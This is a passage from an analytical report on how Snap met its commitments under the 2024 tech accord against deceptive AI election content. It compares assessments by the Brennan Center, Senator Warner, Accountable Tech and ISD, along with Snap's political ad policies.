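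The largest change is in the European Union, where Snap stopped accepting political ads on 1 October 2025. The ban covers ads by or for political actors and ads designed to influence a vote or legislation. Official voting information is exempt, and Snap still considers neutral ads on social issues case by case. On 10 October, new EU rules began to apply that require disclosure and record-keeping for political ads and limit their targeting, as Sifaoui explained in *Political Advertising After the TTPA* (2025). Meta announced a similar exit in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and blamed "unworkable requirements". Snap's policy cites the regulation but gives no reason for the ban. The ban should keep most deceptive political ads off Snapchat in the EU, but it also blocks ads from honest campaigns and does not affect ordinary posts.

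In the United States, Snap still accepted political ads in November 2026, except those for state and local races and ballot initiatives in Washington state. Meta published its plans for the midterms in February, and Google published its own in September in Laurie Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026). In June, Snap's election page had links for the French municipal elections and the 2025 Dutch election but none for the midterms. Snap may have published its plans elsewhere or later in the year. Its general rules on elections applied either way.

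Figures on how Snap enforced those rules will take longer to appear. Snap released its data for the second half of 2025 on 30 June 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, it would release its data for the midterms in mid-2027.

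## What did outside evaluators find?

On 13 February 2025, about six weeks after the pledge period ended, the Brennan Center published what appears to be the only evaluation that scores Snap on the accord. It judged that Snap had met four of the eight commitments and partly met the other four. In 2024, Accountable Tech and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had each compared Snapchat's election policies with those of other platforms, and Senator Warner had questioned the company directly. All of them relied on what Snap published or told them, and neither policy comparison tested Snap's response by uploading a fake video of a candidate.

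### How the Brennan Center scored the signatories

The companies had three chances to report their progress. Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates in September, and the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for more information in December. Snap answered Warner but sent nothing on the other two occasions. Fewer than half of the signatories sent an update for the website, and only 12 replied to the Brennan Center.

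The reviewers rated each commitment as met, partially met or not met, using a scale explained in the Brennan Center appendix *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). To earn "met", a company had to describe specific actions covering most of the accord's examples. A company that offered only part of the evidence, or named broad initiatives without details, got "partially met". The reviewers also used "not met" when a company gave no information. They were stricter where the accord used binding language.

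The evaluators assumed good faith and did not check any company's claims. "Met" therefore means that Snap described enough relevant work, whether or not the work was effective. "Partially met" could mean that Snap had done too little or that it had left something out of its letter.

The reviewers based the final score on each company's best rating on each commitment, so Snap's silence after May 2024 could not lower its score. But the company missed a chance to raise it. Amazon, for example, moved from "partially met" to "met" on the first two commitments after it told the Brennan Center about its watermarks, metadata and model testing.

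| Commitment | Snap | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to reduce risk | Partially met | Met | Not met |
| 2. Assessing models | Partially met | Partially met | Not met |
| 3. Detecting fakes | Partially met | Met | Partially met |
| 4. Responding to fakes | Met | Met | Met |
| 5. Industry cooperation | Partially met | Met | Not met |
| 6. Transparency to the public | Met | Met | Partially met |
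| 7. Work with civil society and experts | Met | Partially met | Partially met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Met | Partially met |

### Why Snap fell short on four commitments

The Brennan Center gave a short reason for each of Snap's partial ratings:

- **Technology (1):** Snap did not mention further research on provenance or support for it.
- **Assessing models (2):** Snap did not mention its chatbot.
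- **Detection (3):** Snap did not describe detecting AI content from outside, or reading the marks attached to it.
- **Industry cooperation (5):** Snap gave no details of its own efforts.

The third reason matters most, because Snap had told Warner that it did not try to detect AI-made posts, and a longer letter would not have changed that. But Snap might have earned a better rating on industry cooperation by explaining what it did.

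The criticism of the chatbot is open to question, because the accord doesn't cover written text. A better reason for the same rating would have been that Snap said little about testing its image tools for election fakes.

TikTok answered all three requests, but its reply to Warner alone earned the same six "met" and two "partially met" ratings as its final score, so the extra replies don't explain its lead over Snap. TikTok did better on technology and detection largely because it was already reading C2PA metadata on uploads. The case for rating TikTok higher on industry cooperation is weaker. Both companies listed memberships, but TikTok could also point to a case study of its labelling and a project for sharing digital fingerprints of images. Snap did better on work with civil society and experts, where it named more of its partners.

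X also answered only Warner, and it skipped several commitments. Snap's reply addressed all eight, while the average reply to Warner covered 75 percent, according to the Brennan Center.

The Brennan Center recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by a board of outside experts. An auditor could have asked Snap for its test results and removal records, which the reviewers had no power to do.

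### What Snap reported on the four public commitments

Most of what is known about Snap's work on commitments 5 to 8 comes from the Brennan Center's summary of its letter to Warner.

On industry cooperation, Snap cited the AI Futures Initiative, run by a technology trade association, and a generative AI committee at the Tech Coalition. The Tech Coalition is an alliance of companies against online child sexual abuse, so its work is only indirectly connected to elections. Snap also reported agreements to share information with other companies, which could matter more than the memberships. If another platform had already identified a fake, a warning or a digital fingerprint could help Snap find copies without any AI detection of its own. But the summary leaves out the partners' names and what information they shared.

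The reviewers rated Snap's transparency commitment "met" after Snap pointed to its twice-yearly reports and its blog posts. That rating looks generous, because Snap's reports don't count removals of deceptive AI election content. The reviewers gave ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, only "partially met", in part because it did not address publishing such removals.

Snap was more specific about its outside partnerships. It said it had worked on official voting information with the UK Electoral Commission, the European Parliament and Vote.org, an American nonprofit that helps people register to vote. It also said it had briefed election authorities in the United States and Europe at their request, and had helped shape a set of voluntary election guidelines for technology companies. Because Snap named several of these partners, a journalist or researcher could ask them what the company did.

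Snap said it was giving money and advertising credits to a group of nonpartisan nonprofits that were preparing a campaign to teach Americans about deceptive synthetic media before the 2024 election, including a public service announcement on political deepfakes. This goes beyond Snap's usual election work and directly addresses the accord's subject. The summary gives no amount and does not name the nonprofits. Snap wrote its letter in May, before the announcement was released, so it could not say how many people saw it. TikTok later told the Brennan Center that its new media literacy videos had drawn more than 80 million views. Those views show that the videos reached people, though not that anyone learned to spot a fake.

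### Senator Warner's questions

Sen. Mark Warner sent the signatories nine questions on 14 May 2024 and gave them ten days to answer, according to his office. He asked about labels, detection tools and public education, including how many people had engaged with it. He also asked whether victims of impersonation could report it, whether public figures had a separate reporting tool, and whether each company would join a common database of content that broke the rules.

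Snap replied by the deadline. The Brennan Center's summary of its reply lists reporting tools and information sharing, but no separate tool for public figures or promise to join a database. A candidate who found a deepfake on Snapchat could still use the ordinary reporting tools or ask an election authority to contact Snap.

*Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists 20 companies that answered and four that did not: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Warner thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement" but complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. He also found little sustained work with local media and election officials, few clear ways for victims of impersonation to get help, and no robust, standard system for companies to share information.

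Warner criticised the companies as a group without singling out Snap. His complaint about local work fits Snap fairly well, since the partners Snap named were national or international bodies and Snap briefed election authorities on request. A county election office facing a fake notice about its polling places would have had to know whom to contact at Snap. His complaint about enforcement fits too. Snap described several layers of review, but the Brennan Center's summary does not include how many people worked on elections or how much Snap spent.

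On 16 March 2026, Warner wrote again, this time to Snap and 16 other companies, some of which had never signed the accord. His office published the letter, which recommended measures instead of asking questions as he had before. He asked social media platforms to check uploads for content credentials and watermarks, and to use detection software on fakes that had neither. He also asked them to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, with protections for victims. His recommendations for makers of AI tools included sharing their detection methods with other companies and giving trusted journalists a quick way to check suspect media.

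Both lists apply to Snap. The request to screen uploads is the most awkward for the company because it conflicts with the moderation approach it described to Warner in 2024. A public database would give outsiders a set of actual fakes that Snap had found and removed, which they have lacked so far.

Warner wrote that deceptive media before the 2024 election, including the fake Biden robocalls, had "largely failed" to meaningfully affect the elections. The Brennan Center also saw no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. The fakes may have had little effect for reasons unrelated to the accord, so neither assessment is evidence that it worked.

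### Where Snapchat stood on the day of the signing

Accountable Tech's *Democracy by Design* (2024) scored ten platforms on their published policies and design as of 16 February 2024, the day Snap signed the accord. The scores are therefore a baseline for Snapchat and don't measure what the pledge achieved.

Accountable Tech compared ten platforms' policies with its own recommendations for protecting elections. It gave four points for a sufficient policy, two for a partial one and none for a missing one, and left out recommendations that did not apply to a platform. Snapchat scored 41 percent, third behind TikTok at 62 percent and Facebook at 53 percent. Accountable Tech considered all ten platforms to be failing, although its standard was demanding and went well beyond AI.

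Snapchat had the highest score of the ten platforms, 58 percent, for features that slow the spread of false content. It was the only one to get full marks for a "circuit breaker", which holds back a fast-spreading post until someone reviews it. Its lead was narrow, however, and depended on the researchers leaving out a recommendation about prompts on shared articles, because Snapchat users cannot share articles. A zero for that recommendation would have dropped Snapchat to 50 percent, behind Facebook and TikTok. Leaving it out was fair, but a one-point gap means little when a single scoring decision can reverse it.

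Snapchat scored 50 percent on measures against election manipulation. It got full marks for banning deepfakes of public figures and faked evidence of election irregularities. It lost points because it did not require advertisers to disclose AI in political ads and, as far as Accountable Tech could tell, gave users little control over what its algorithms recommended.

Snap's weakest category was transparency, at 17 percent. Snap published reports twice a year, but the researchers found no enforcement data specific to election misinformation, no figures on election staff and no access to data for independent researchers. The Brennan Center gave Snap a "met" on transparency a year later, but the two groups were asking for different things. The accord's signatories promised mainly to tell the public about their policies and actions, while Accountable Tech wanted data that outsiders could use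 to check whether those policies worked.

### How Snapchat compared in September 2024

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, compared Snapchat, Meta, X, YouTube and TikTok less than two months before the American election. *US Election Platform Preparedness Comparative Analysis* (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) answers 39 questions about each platform, based on its policies and statements the companies sent the researchers. The most relevant answers are below.

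| Question | Snapchat | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Does it remove or limit harmful synthetic media of candidates and officials? | Yes | Partial for Meta, X and YouTube; unclear for TikTok |
| Does it exempt politicians from any rules? | No | Yes for all four |
| Can outside fact-checkers review political ads? | Yes | No for Meta and X; unclear for YouTube |
| Does it allow synthetic or misleadingly edited media in political ads? | No | Yes for Meta, X and YouTube |
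| Does it have a public library of US ads? | Partial | Yes for Meta and YouTube; partial for X; no for TikTok |
| Do researchers have direct data access to study elections? | No | Partial for all four |

TikTok does not accept political ads, so the questions about their content do not apply to it.

Snapchat's written rules on fakes and politicians were the strictest of the five platforms. Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) wrote in their main report, *US Election Platform Preparedness*, that Snap's rule on manipulated media stood out for its "clarity and ease of comprehension". They worried that the other four platforms' vague terms would lead to inconsistent enforcement. A clear rule is easier for users to follow and for moderators to apply, although it doesn't help moderators recognise a convincing fake.

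Frances-Wright and colleagues overstate Snap's ban on synthetic media in ads, because they based their answer on a rule that covers only manipulation "for false or misleading purposes". Accountable Tech had read the policy more closely and concluded that Snap would accept AI-made ads that otherwise met its guidelines. The answer on the ads library was "partial" because Snap offered a downloadable report that covered only political ads. That is a minor limitation for a study of election deepfakes, since political ads matter most.

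The two groups also disagreed about the circuit breaker. Accountable Tech gave Snapchat full marks for it, but ISD answered "no" when it assessed whether Snapchat had a system for reviewing viral content. Snap had told Warner in May that people reviewed any content reaching a large audience. ISD may have wanted a more formal system, or its researchers may have missed Snap's description of this one. The disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single "yes" or "no".

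On several points that both groups covered, Snapchat's position in September was the same as on the day of the signing. It banned deepfakes of candidates, did not label state-run media and gave researchers no direct access to its data.

Frances-Wright and colleagues were more critical of Snap's openness about organised disinformation. Snap did not commit to publishing its findings on disinformation networks, and they called this a "significant gap in transparency compared to its peers". Snap answered that Snapchat's design made it a "highly inefficient" tool for such networks. That is plausible for an app built around messages between friends, but the researchers could not tell how often Snap looked for these networks.

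### Why outsiders could not check more

ISD planned to follow its policy comparison with studies of enforcement. It later sampled political ads on Snapchat and found no violations. This came closer to testing what Snap did than the policy comparison had, but it covered only ads, which Snap stores in a public archive. Ordinary posts were harder to study because researchers had no direct access to the data.

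On 13 August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) sent Snap a letter about researcher access. They cited a stress test of technology companies' ad archives that Mozilla and the research group Check First had published in April.

Snapchat's format makes outside evaluation even harder. Frances-Wright and colleagues called short-lived content a "black box" for researchers, because livestreams and 24-hour stories leave little or no trace to study afterwards. Stories are central to Snapchat. If someone had posted a deepfake of a candidate to a public story the day before the election, a researcher who started looking a week later would probably have found nothing, whether Snap had removed the fake or it had expired.
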